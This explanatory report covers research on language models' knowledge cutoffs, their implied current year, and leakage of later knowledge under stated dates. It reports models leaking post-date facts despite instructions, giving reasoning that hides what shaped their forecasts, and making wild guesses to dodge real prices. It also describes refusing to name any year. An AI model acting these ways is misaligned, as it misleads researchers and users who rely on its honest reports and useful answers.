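For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that were new that month. They then fit a model's monthly scores with a curve that stays high, declines in a straight line and then stays low. This suits knowledge that fades gradually better than a single cutoff does. A tester could adapt their method to a new model as follows.

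1. Note the developer's stated cutoffs and the release date. The weights can't contain anything from after the model's release, unless the developer has since updated them.
2. Turn off web search and use the model without a system prompt. Otherwise the prompt may supply later facts, like the notice about suspended models that Willison (2026) quotes.
3. Write the same number of questions for each month, from a year before the release to a few months after it. Choose facts that nobody could have predicted and keep the mix of subjects constant. The months after the release show how often the model guesses correctly.
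4. Ask each question several times, always in a new conversation. Use one version that forces a choice between four answers and another that allows "I don't know". If the model often chooses correctly in the first but declines in the second, it is holding back knowledge.
5. Give the same questions to a newer model. If it also does badly on certain months, those questions may be too hard.
6. Average the scores by month, fit the three-part curve, and report both the last month at the high level and the first at the low level.
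7. Repeat the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the questions. Li and colleagues regard a date as well located if the middle 90% of these results span no more than six months.

For the invented model with data to December 2025, the high level would end around August 2025 and the low level would begin around January 2026. Someone asking it for tax advice should check anything that changed after August. A researcher testing its forecasts should use only events from January 2026 or later.

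## What a model takes the current year to be, and what a stated date changes

OLMo 2 7B is an open language model whose training data run to December 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked its base version for the current year, its answers averaged 2016. But when the model continued sentences about particular years, it was more likely to use the past tense for years up to 2023 and the present or future tense for years from 2024 on. The researchers call the year a model names its declarative current year, and the year at which its verbs switch tense its associative current year.

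### The year in a model's verbs

To find the associative current year, the researchers gave base models unfinished sentences of the form "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of different verbs coming next. They added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and those of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They combined the present and future because English often uses one verb for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future total is larger than the past total. If a model gives the past verbs 70% and the present and future verbs 25% for 2021, but 40% and 55% for 2022, its associative current year is 2022.

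Across 13 base models with data ending between 2020 and 2023, the year at which a model's verbs switched differed from its training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Eight models switched one or two years before their data ended, and one switched a year late. The perplexity method, which looks for the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years on the same models. Almost all of that gap comes from the eight newer models, on which the perplexity method was off by about four years and the verb method by just over one. On the five models with data to September 2020, both methods were off by about half a year or less.

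Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. OLMo 2 7B accounted for over half of the remaining error, because with this wording its verbs didn't switch until January 2029.

Van Adrichem's team found the same shift from past to present tense with odder openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and with sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]".

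### Where each year comes from

The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 2's training data, so the researchers could compare the model's verbs with those in the text it had learned from. Pre-training had two stages, first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. In a sample of each stage's data, the researchers counted the verbs directly after "In [year] there" and, separately, the verbs anywhere in a sentence containing a year. They then found the year at which each set of counts switched from past to future tense.

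| Source of the verbs | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

Like the counts, the models' associative years stayed fairly stable within each stage and moved later between stages. This is good evidence that a model picks up its associative year from the mix of dates and tenses in its pre-training text.

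The researchers measured the declarative year by averaging a model's answers to ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for assistants. The base versions of OLMo 2 did not answer consistently. After the second stage, the 1B model's answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), both model sizes answered 2023 to every prompt, with probabilities of 50% to 60%. Later training changed this very little.

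SFT might have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because the example conversations mention 2023 so often. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the 1B model again on altered examples. When they added 200 to every number between 1000 and 9999, or subtracted 15, the model's declarative year moved by almost exactly the same amount. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model gave 2021 for every prompt.

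Both explanations are therefore partly right. Learning to answer questions made the model's answers consistent, and the years in the examples determined which year it gave. Van Adrichem's team concludes that models learn the declarative year only after pre-training. That seems slightly too strong, because the model that saw no years during SFT must have learned 2021 mostly from pre-training.

### Tracing the year inside the network

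At each token, every layer of a language model updates a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents what the model has computed so far. The researchers looked for the part of those activations that carries information about the year.

The first method was to run OLMo 2 7B on a sentence about one year, such as 1960, and on another about a different year, such as 2040, then copy a small part of the second run's activations into the first. If that part encodes whether a year is past or future, the model should now continue "In 1960, there" with "will". An algorithm used about 20,000 pairs of sentences to search for a single direction in activation space that made this copying work. It found one at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22.

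Several checks support this result. Swapping along a random direction gave the intended tense only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where the tense should have stayed the same. The search found nothing in a network with random weights. Swapping in activations from phrases like "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed. But activations from sums such as "16 * 1850 + 1953 is" worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers, and rarely in the last ones. The early layers therefore seem to respond to anything that looks like a year, even if it isn't one.

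The second method switched off parts of the network by setting their output to zero at a single token, five layers at a time. For the verb task, the largest effects came from the year in early layers and from the final word in later layers. Earlier research found that models recall facts in a similar way, first looking up an attribute of a name and then passing it to the word where it is needed.

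The researchers switched off parts of the network while it answered four versions of the direct question, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". This time the important tokens and layers changed with the wording. The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because these networks tend to direct spare attention there.

These results suggest two mechanisms, but the evidence about the declarative year is weaker. The researchers didn't try the swap on direct questions, and failing to find a common location doesn't prove there isn't one. Stronger evidence comes from attempts to change one of the two years and see whether the other changes too.

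### Trying to change the year

The simplest attempt was a system prompt reading "The current year is [year]". Van Adrichem and colleagues tested every year from 1900 to 2250 on a 1B model that they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt. Its declarative year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases and its associative year in 1.7%. Its verbs switched tense somewhere between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave. Without that fine-tuning, the model's answer to the direct question matched the prompt in only 50.7% of cases. Models seem to need training on dated prompts before they use them reliably.

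The researchers also tried SFT on examples with shifted years and two kinds of weight editing, which changes a small set of weights to alter one association. The first edit targeted the answer to "The current year is", and the second targeted the link between years and verb tenses. Each cell in the table shows the declarative year followed by the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | SFT on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to verb tense |
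|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and barely affected the other. If both years came from one stored value, editing that value should have changed both.

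SFT on shifted years came closest to moving both. It put the associative year within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, and within eight for 2058, but it couldn't move the year back to 1988 or forward to 2223. The system prompt's success with 2029 is weaker than it looks, because the prompted model's verbs fit that target much less well than those of the model with edited verb tenses. On a measure of verb fit across all years, where lower is better, the prompted model scored 0.91 and the edited-tense model 0.09.

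The problem persisted in larger and newer models. The researchers tried system prompts, but not the other methods, on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The table shows how often the year given by some of these models exactly matched the year in the prompt.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
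| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Qwen 3.5 27B is the main exception, since its verbs followed the prompt for just over half of the years. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B are also unusual because their verbs followed the prompt more often than their direct answers did, by a wide margin for Gemma and a very small one for Qwen. Size doesn't explain the pattern, as the 9B Qwen model's verbs hardly ever followed the prompt. These figures count only exact matches, so they don't distinguish a model that was a year off from one that ignored the prompt. The study didn't test the leading commercial models, which are far larger than these.

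### Whether verb tense shows what a model believes

A simple count of words, which involves no beliefs about today's date, switches tense at nearly the same year as OLMo 2. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the associative year is what a model really believes about the present, or that the declarative year is merely something it has learned to recite.

The prompt experiments may also be an unfair test of belief. Outside fiction, almost nobody has written "In 2040 there was". A model that treats 2058 as the current year could therefore still fail because such phrases are rare in its training data.

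The researchers found no sign of a settled belief about the present in two other tests. When prompts named an event instead of a year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 always preferred the past tense, even for events in 2026 and 2028. When asked for the most recent winner or holder of each of 18 titles, such as the Nobel Peace Prize, the base models gave an answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer more than half of these questions.

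The study also doesn't connect the associative year to anything else a model does. An assistant told that the year is 2026 might write "in 2025 there will be" and still calculate someone's age correctly. So although the associative year is good evidence of when a base model's training text was written, it is weak evidence of what an assistant will assume about the current date.

### Telling a model to ignore what came later

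A correct declarative year is enough for dating a letter, but economists and historians often want a stated date to limit the knowledge a model uses. They tell a model that it is 2008, ask for a forecast for 2009, and compare the forecast with what happened. This tests forecasting only if the model uses nothing it learned about 2009. Gao and colleagues call this kind of instruction a prompted knowledge cutoff in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025). Later knowledge that still gets into the answer is called leakage.

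Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured leakage in four tasks:

- predicting the share price of one of seven large technology companies a year ahead
- giving the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a shipwreck, that happened a week, a month or a year after the stated date
- listing facts about a Wikipedia topic that were known by the stated date
- listing notable computer science papers from the stated year that had appeared by the stated date.

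For the first two tasks, the researchers first asked each question without a stated date and kept only those the model answered correctly, because a model can't leak a fact it hasn't learned. They counted a share price as leaked if the model's answer was within 3% of the real price, and an event if the model gave its real date. They counted a Wikipedia fact as leaked if it appeared in the latest version of the page but not in the version from the stated date.

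The table shows the percentage of leakage for three models from 2024. The first figure in each cell is for a prompt that only stated the date, the second for one that also told the model not to use later information, and the third for one that asked it to check its first answer for leakage.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 87, 7, 5 | 87, 44, 26 | 36, 6, 7 |
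| Events a week later | 67, 38, 34 | 60, 27, 3 | 97, 98, 20 |
| Events a year later | 12, 4, 4 | 28, 2, 4 | 86, 72, 4 |
| Wikipedia facts | 13, 10, 13 | 20, 21, 23 | 14, 14, 15 |
| Papers | 82, 86, 81 | 66, 81, 40 | 78, 77, 39 |

Stating a date by itself had very little effect in most of these tasks. An explicit instruction helped a lot with share prices, but the improvement is partly misleading. GPT-4o's average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, so it was avoiding the real prices by making wild guesses. One version of the follow-up prompt told the model to consider the real price when checking its answer, and a model that changes its forecast because it is too close to the real price is still using that price.

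The event questions have a different flaw, because asking on what date a particular ship ran aground reveals that it did. A model that gives the date may be answering the question as written instead of ignoring the stated date. But the wording was the same for events a week and a year from the stated date, so it can't explain why leakage was higher for the nearer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble judging whether a nearby event falls before or after the stated date.

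The papers task probably depends even more on this, because to list papers from the first half of 2014, a model has to know the month each one appeared, and text that discusses a paper rarely mentions the month. A model could try to follow the instruction and still fail because it can't date its own knowledge precisely.

### The same forecast with a false date

Leakage is harder to detect in a forecast, because a model can forecast accurately without having seen the outcome. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) avoid judging accuracy by giving a model the same statistics under two different dates and checking whether its forecasts change.

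One pair of prompts gives the model US figures of 3.0% for interest rates, 3.6% for growth and 3.5% for inflation, and the model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead. The stated current date is 15 May 2005 in one prompt and 15 February 2030 in the other. Both prompts include an instruction to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except these statistics. A model that follows this instruction has the same information to use in both cases, so its two sets of forecasts should be similar. They will differ if it uses knowledge of what happened in 2005 and 2006.

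The researchers ran this test for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and three economic measures, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed it. Their forecasts differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the statistics for November 2008, every model forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when the prompt stated the real date than when it stated the false one. With the real date, the models usually treated the figures as the start of a recession.

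The models' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their forecasts. Kimi-K2 explicitly mentioned stress in the financial system, which it should not have had information about. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a sensible argument from the statistics alone. Only the comparison with 2030, where it cited inflation as the concern given the same statistics, suggested that something else had influenced its forecast.

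A second version of the test sets the knowledge limit at the forecast date, as researchers usually do. All three models failed this version too, though here a difference could arise without leakage. A model told that it is May 2021 may legitimately use information about the pandemic, which it can't apply to figures supposedly from 2030. But some responses contained clear leakage. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

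Eliseev and Seleznev note that a model might fail their tests because it reacts to the number 2030 itself, or because it treats the forecast date as the real limit on its knowledge. To check the first possibility, they gave the models statistics with various dates up to 2035, all beyond the models' knowledge. The forecasts changed with the date in some cases, particularly Qwen3's, but usually much less than they did between the real and false dates. The tests are therefore good evidence that these models' forecasts for past years can't be trusted as a measure of skill, but they don't show how much leakage improved the forecasts' accuracy.

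### Memories without clear dates

A model that tries to ignore everything learned after a given day still needs to know what people knew on that day. Economic statistics are a good test of this because each has a known release date and agencies often revise the figures later. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) used them in *Total Recall?* to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet without internet access.

Researchers asked a model for US growth in each quarter as the government first published it, and separately for the final revised figure. They then calculated which weighted average of the two published figures best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. The best match was about 66% first figure and 34% revised figure when they asked for the first figure, and 41% and 59% when they asked for the revised one. The model had evidently blended the two. A forecaster at the time could not have known the revisions,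 so even a model's description of the "current" state of the economy may contain leakage of later data.

The researchers also tested whether unexpected growth in one quarter affected the model's answer for the previous quarter. They found no sign of this in a simple comparison, but a relationship appeared once they accounted for other growth figures and professional forecasts. They call this evidence preliminary.

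Their test of release dates is easier to interpret. For each day in the 60 weeks starting in January 2014, they asked the model to suppose it was 5 p.m. that day and to name the latest month for which a statistic was available. They asked ten times for each of 13 statistics. On 20.2% of days, the model named a month whose data the government had not yet released in most of its answers for at least one statistic. The rate for any single statistic was below 7%, but the combined rate was higher because the errors fell on different days.

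Most mistakes came within a few days of the real release. The government published the December 2014 unemployment figures unusually late, on 9 January 2015, and the model treated them as available earlier in January. It seems to have learned the normal schedule but not the exception. The researchers then told it to choose new data whenever it was at least 51% sure they had been released. For inflation, this nearly eliminated out-of-date answers but increased leakage. The new instruction only traded one error for another because the model didn't have a precise date to work from.

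Crane and colleagues point out that training text doesn't always include the date it was written. A sentence about growth in 2009 could have been written the week the figure came out or in a textbook ten years later. If a model can't tell these apart, no instruction about dates will enable it to.

### What a bare date brings back

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measures how much a model remembers when the prompt contains almost nothing but a date. The researchers named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked models whether US growth was above or below 2%. They didn't tell the models to ignore anything, so the study measures the memory that could leak, not whether models obey a stated date.

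They scored the answers with AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong-growth quarter above a randomly chosen weak-growth one. Guessing should give 0.5. To check this, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a separate version trained on text up to the end of each year. When each question went to a version whose training text ended before the quarter in question, the score was 0.48. But the 2011 version scored 0.60 on quarters after its training text ended, and 0.64 overall. A model can apparently do better than chance by associating certain dates with good times.

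Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them clearly beat the ChronoGPT versions that could not have learned the answers, so they have memorized something, though not very precisely. They could distinguish good years from bad ones but could not reliably distinguish quarters within a year. Comparing the weakest model's 0.66 with 0.5 would have exaggerated how much it had memorized, because a model can score 0.64 having memorized very little.

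The researchers then tested whether this memory improves a forecast. They had the models read statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates, and used the readings in an estimate of growth in the current quarter. The error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower with models whose training data might include the outcome than with ChronoGPT versions whose training data couldn't. The test covered too few quarters to detect an improvement smaller than about 9% to 13%, so it doesn't show whether leakage helps.

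The same paper cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which found that telling a model to ignore what it knows leaves a 52% gap between its behaviour and true ignorance. The safest options are to use events from after a model's release or a model trained only on older text. Models trained only on older text are often less capable, and Arunkumar and colleagues note that the available ones are small.

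### Writing in the style of a stated date

A stated date can also be an instruction about style. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, and told it when each book was published. They used a small network, trained on American English from 1810 to 2009, to estimate the dates of both the genuine passages and the continuations. The estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the genuine passages and in the twenty-first century for GPT-4o's continuations.

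The researchers measured the difference between the two sets of estimates with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.31 after one sample of period prose and 0.35 after twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a much smaller model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on about two thousand period passages did better, at 0.002.

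People were harder to fool. The researchers chose topics that have changed greatly since 1914, such as Alsace, which was then German, and beri-beri, a disease many people then blamed on a fungus. For each question, they asked expert readers to pick the genuine answer from four, one from a period book and three from models. Readers picked the genuine answer 56% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time and GPT-4o's 10%.

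The models were instructed to leave out later knowledge, but they sometimes leaked it by mentioning what they were leaving out. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers included a disclaimer that something was not yet known in 1914, a statement nobody could have written that year.

For *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of who is supposed to be answering, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Some questions ask for facts or reasoning as of that date, and others ask for a passage or line of dialogue that such a person might have written.

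The researchers scored the style of each answer with a date predictor, a small network they trained to estimate publication dates. It spreads its estimate over 36 date bins instead of naming a single year. During training, it got some credit for bins close to the right one, so dating an 1870 text to 1880 counted as a smaller mistake than dating it to 1980. The researchers then compared its estimates for a model's answers with those for genuine passages of similar date and length. A date fidelity score of 100 means that the predictor couldn't distinguish the two groups. The researchers' other network, which tells genuine period prose from imitations, gives a similar score for authenticity.

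| Model | Facts and reasoning | Period writing | Date fidelity | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 63 | 54 | 99 | 88 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 23 | 33 | 88 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92 | 72 | 92 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 71 | 99 | 24 |

The first two columns measure content, which a Claude model judged by comparing each answer with genuine and false ones. For period writing, the researchers set the scale so that a genuine passage scores 90 on average. GPT-6 Astra falls well short of genuine writers in content, despite its nearly perfect date fidelity. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 made its writing much more authentic but made it worse at filling gaps in period texts and answering factual questions. Talkie-1930 has no later knowledge to leak, but it had trouble with the questions.

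The description of the writer affects what a model produces. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 descriptions from other questions, its score for period writing fell from 68 to 54. Reasoning models could also recognise many of their own failures. When the researchers showed them one of their weak answers next to a genuine one, the models chose the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time.

The column for facts and reasoning includes 234 questions. Nobody could have answered 62 of them at the stated date, so a model should decline those. If all 234 count equally, GPT-6 Astra's score of 96 means that it failed at most about nine of the 62. GPT-4o leaked much more than this in ExAnte on events a week after the stated date, but declining to state a fact that nobody knew yet is easier than making a forecast without letting knowledge of the outcome influence it.

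## Estimating today's date from inside a conversation

A model that receives no date can still estimate one. It can start from the latest period it remembers, add time based on how long models usually stay in use, and narrow the estimate using any clues in the conversation. A person judging the estimate can follow the same steps.

1. Estimate where the model's knowledge seems to end, using the latest months from which it can recall several events.
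2. Move that date later, because the last months of training data are usually thin.
3. Add the usual time between the end of the training data and release.
4. Add the time that the model may already have been in service.
5. Adjust the result to fit any evidence in the conversation.
6. Give a best guess with a range, or look the date up if a tool allows it.

Suppose a model's knowledge seems to end in March 2025. Adding four months, because the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered, puts the end of its training data in July 2025. Adding seven more for the gap before release puts its release in February 2026. If people use the model at a steady rate for the next 14 months, today is equally likely to be any day from February 2026 to April 2027. The best single guess is the midpoint, September 2026.

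The user then uploads a file with the results of the US midterm elections. The model has no information about the vote itself, but it has the date set by law, 3 November 2026. November 2026 is therefore the terminus post quem for both the file and today's date, which rules out the first nine of the 14 months. If the remaining five are still equally likely, the estimate moves to about January 2027. People tend to share news soon after it appears, which would move the estimate slightly back towards November.

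The weakest part of this calculation is the fixed end date of April 2027, because some models stay in use much longer. If the model had kept 10% of its probability for later dates, that share would rise to 24% once the file ruled out the first nine months. A model that gave later dates no probability would have to treat a document from August 2027 as impossible, and might decide that the document was fake rather than that its own estimate was wrong.

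### How long models take to appear and how long they last

Developers publish most of the dates needed to replace these invented lags. Retirement dates for Claude models come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI keeps a similar list. OpenAI's *GPT-5* and *GPT-5.6 Sol* give those models' cutoffs, and Google's changelog lists its releases and shutdowns. The two Gemini cutoffs are from Google's documentation, as reported in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (Yesilyurt, 2026).

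| Model | Training data cutoff | Release | Retirement | Months from cutoff to release | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 2 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 3 | 14 |
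| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 22 September 2027 or later | 3 | at least 12 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | July 2026 | not announced | 5 | unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 16 | 5 |

The average lag from cutoff to release is about six months, close to the seven in the example, but hardly any of these models had a lag near the average. Anthropic took two to four months, OpenAI five and ten, and Google ten and sixteen. A model that knows which company developed it should therefore use that company's record, but expect it to change. OpenAI's lag has shortened since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists cutoffs of 18 May and 1 June 2026 for two models labeled "Latest". These are probably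 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks product support periods. Their lag would then be about six months.

These lags start from the end of the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out two months after that point, but eight months after its reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Someone who allowed for thin data in step 2 and then added eight months in step 3 would count the six months between those two dates twice.

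How long a model stays in service depends on the product as well as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced the model's API release on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT about six months later, on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), but API customers can use it until 11 December. GPT-4o also left ChatGPT on 13 February, while its August 2024 API version is due to run until January 2027, 29 months in all. OpenAI can withdraw preview versions much sooner, with as little as two weeks' notice, compared with at least six months for an ordinary model.

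A model's retirement date is not a reliable latest possible date for a conversation, because people may keep using the model afterwards. Anthropic announced that it retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its website. Its training data ended in August 2023, so anyone using it now is more than three years past its cutoff. Open models have no enforceable retirement date. Google released the open model Gemma 4 in April 2026, and NVIDIA's page for the model lists a training cutoff of January 2025. Anyone who has downloaded the weights could still be running them in 2036.

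Assuming that a model is used evenly throughout its time in service is also a simplification. Many users switch when a newer model comes out, so the early months should probably count more than the late ones. Developers don't publish the monthly usage figures needed to calculate how much more.

### Trying the procedure on real models

A rough check is to apply the invented lags (four, seven and 14 months) to real models and compare the results with the dates when the models became available. Each starting point below is the month in which Pęzik and colleagues found the last drop in that model's knowledge of the news.

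| Model | Knowledge seems to end | Estimated period of use | Actual period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2025 | December 2025 to February 2027 | November 2025 to January 2027 |
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | September 2025 to November 2026 | August 2025 to December 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | November 2025 to January 2027 | May 2025 to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | December 2024 | November 2025 to January 2027 | November 2025 to March 2026 |

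The first two estimates are within a month at both ends, but partly by luck. For Claude Opus 4.5, the four months allowed for thin data were too few and the seven allowed for release were too many, so the errors cancelled out. For GPT-5, the errors also cancelled out, but four months was too many and seven was too few.

The procedure did worse on Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic released the model only two months after its training data ended. The procedure's best guess would have been June 2026, the month Anthropic retired the model. In the model's first weeks, assuming that it was still December 2024 would have been more accurate. But over the model's whole time in service, the procedure would have been off by about six months on average, while assuming that no time had passed would have been off by almost a year. Using Anthropic's own lags would have removed most of the remaining error.

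### Ranking the clues in a conversation

A single reliable date in the conversation is better evidence of today's date than all of this arithmetic. The table ranks the common kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it usually gives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Today's date | Software may insert a fixed default, or a user may return to a conversation weeks after it began |
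| Tool or search results | Today's date from a clock, or an earliest date from the newest page | A test computer's clock may be wrong, and a search may return only old pages |
| File timestamps | An earliest date | Copying a file can reset its timestamp, and a file may be years old |
| Software versions | An earliest date | Old versions stay in use for years, and the model may not know when a new one came out |
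| Events mentioned | An earliest date | The text may be fiction, a plan or a forecast |
| The user's word | Today's date | The user may be joking, role-playing or mistyping |

The order reflects how easily each kind of evidence can be wrong, and there are exceptions. A clock the model has just read is more reliable than a date that software wrote into the prompt at the start of a long conversation. The user's word is last because a user can type any date, but nearly everyone knows what year it is. If a user mentions that it is 2027 and nothing contradicts this, the model should accept it.

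The middle rows give only an earliest date, so the newest item matters most. If a folder contains 200 files from 2024 and one from October 2026, today is October 2026 or later, provided the computer's clock was right. The 200 older files are not evidence against this, because people keep old files.

In an informal experiment for the post *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, the blogger sphelps asked several models what they could infer from the conversation alone about the world after their training. Through their ordinary web interfaces, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro all reported the date as 9 May 2026. The blogger published only one response from each, and the models may have partly invented what they reported about their hidden prompts.

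Claude Opus 4.7 had high confidence about what date its prompt gave, but only medium to high confidence that the date was true, because a tester could have frozen it. It suggested checking a current news headline, which would take seconds and would support or undermine most of its other conclusions.

The same model had different clues when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The computer was running version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, which the model inferred had been released after its training. It also recognised that it was relying on a single piece of text, which could be a typo or a vendor's own numbering.

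Version names that look like dates also need care. From the identifier "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", the web version inferred that Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on or near 1 October 2025, but the release was two weeks later. A model can make a much larger error by relying on its own name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If a customer's system prompt still calls the model Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newer model could use the wrong release date in its estimate.

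### When the clues conflict

The stated date conflicts with other evidence when something in the conversation is newer than that date, or when the model learned about later events in training. An older file, such as one from March when the prompt gives a date in May, is consistent with the stated date. If software inserts the Llama 3.1 template's default date of 26 July 2024 and the model can describe events from 2025, the default can't be today's date.

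When dates in a conversation conflict, a model should usually use the later one, as long as the evidence for it is genuine. Out-of-date information often gets into a conversation by accident, through default settings, saved web pages and prompts that nobody has revised, but a conversation can't contain genuine text from the future.

Suppose a system prompt gives the date as 15 September 2026, but the user pastes in an invoice dated 3 December 2026. Assume that 2% of system prompts contain a date that is months old, and that a user with such a prompt has a 10% chance of pasting in an invoice like this one. If the prompt is right, someone must have mistyped the invoice or dated it in advance, so assume the chance of seeing it is 0.5%. Bayes's rule then raises the probability that the prompt is out of date from 2% to 29%, which still leaves September as the better guess.

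The model then runs a search and finds a news story from December. If the chance of finding such a story is 30% when the prompt is out of date and 0.5% otherwise, the probability that the prompt is out of date rises to 96%. The second clue has this much effect only because it is independent of the first. Two timestamps from the same computer would not be independent, because a wrong clock would affect both.

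If the model has no search tool, it can ask the user for the date in one short question. This is worth doing when the answer depends on the exact date, as with a legal deadline. For a question about the French Revolution, the model can ignore the conflict.

Sometimes the operator sets a false date on purpose, for instance to test forecasts or run a historical role-play. The model can then write as if it were 2008 without concluding that it is 2008.

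### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes the current date and the date the model's reliable knowledge ends, with an instruction to allow for the time between them. The model can therefore skip the first four steps of the procedure, but it still has to work out which facts have probably changed since its knowledge ends, such as who holds an office or which product is the newest.

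That prompt doesn't apply to the API, where the estimate matters most. Developers who use the API can avoid the problem by having their software read the server's clock and add the date to each conversation, since a date typed in once will soon be wrong.

Anthropic warns users on its help page that models may not know about events after their cutoffs and may answer questions about them inaccurately. Yesilyurt notes that Google expects users to turn on search for facts from after January 2025. Search results also help with estimating today's date, which can't be earlier than the publication date of the newest page.

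### Naming a year

Without a stated date, a model can make two opposite mistakes. One is to assume that no time has passed since its training. The model in the worked example would then answer "2025", which is wrong on every day of its estimated period of use. The mistake also affects questions that don't mention today's date. If a user asked how many years are left on a passport that expires in 2030, the model would say five, when four is far more likely.

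The other mistake is to refuse to name a year because the year is uncertain. Before the user uploads the election file, 11 of the 14 possible months are in 2026, so the model can assign 2026 a 79% probability. The file reduces this to about 40% and makes 2027 the better answer. In both cases, answering only "I can't know what year it is" withholds useful information about the date from the user.

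A useful reply to the first version of the question would be: "I can't see a calendar, but it's probably 2026. My best guess is September, but it could be anywhere from February 2026 to April 2027." If the user asks for a single year, the model should say only "2026". The range is based on lags that are themselves guesses, so the model should treat it as likely, but not certain, to contain the date, and drop it as soon as a reliable date appears.

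## Why models refuse to believe the date

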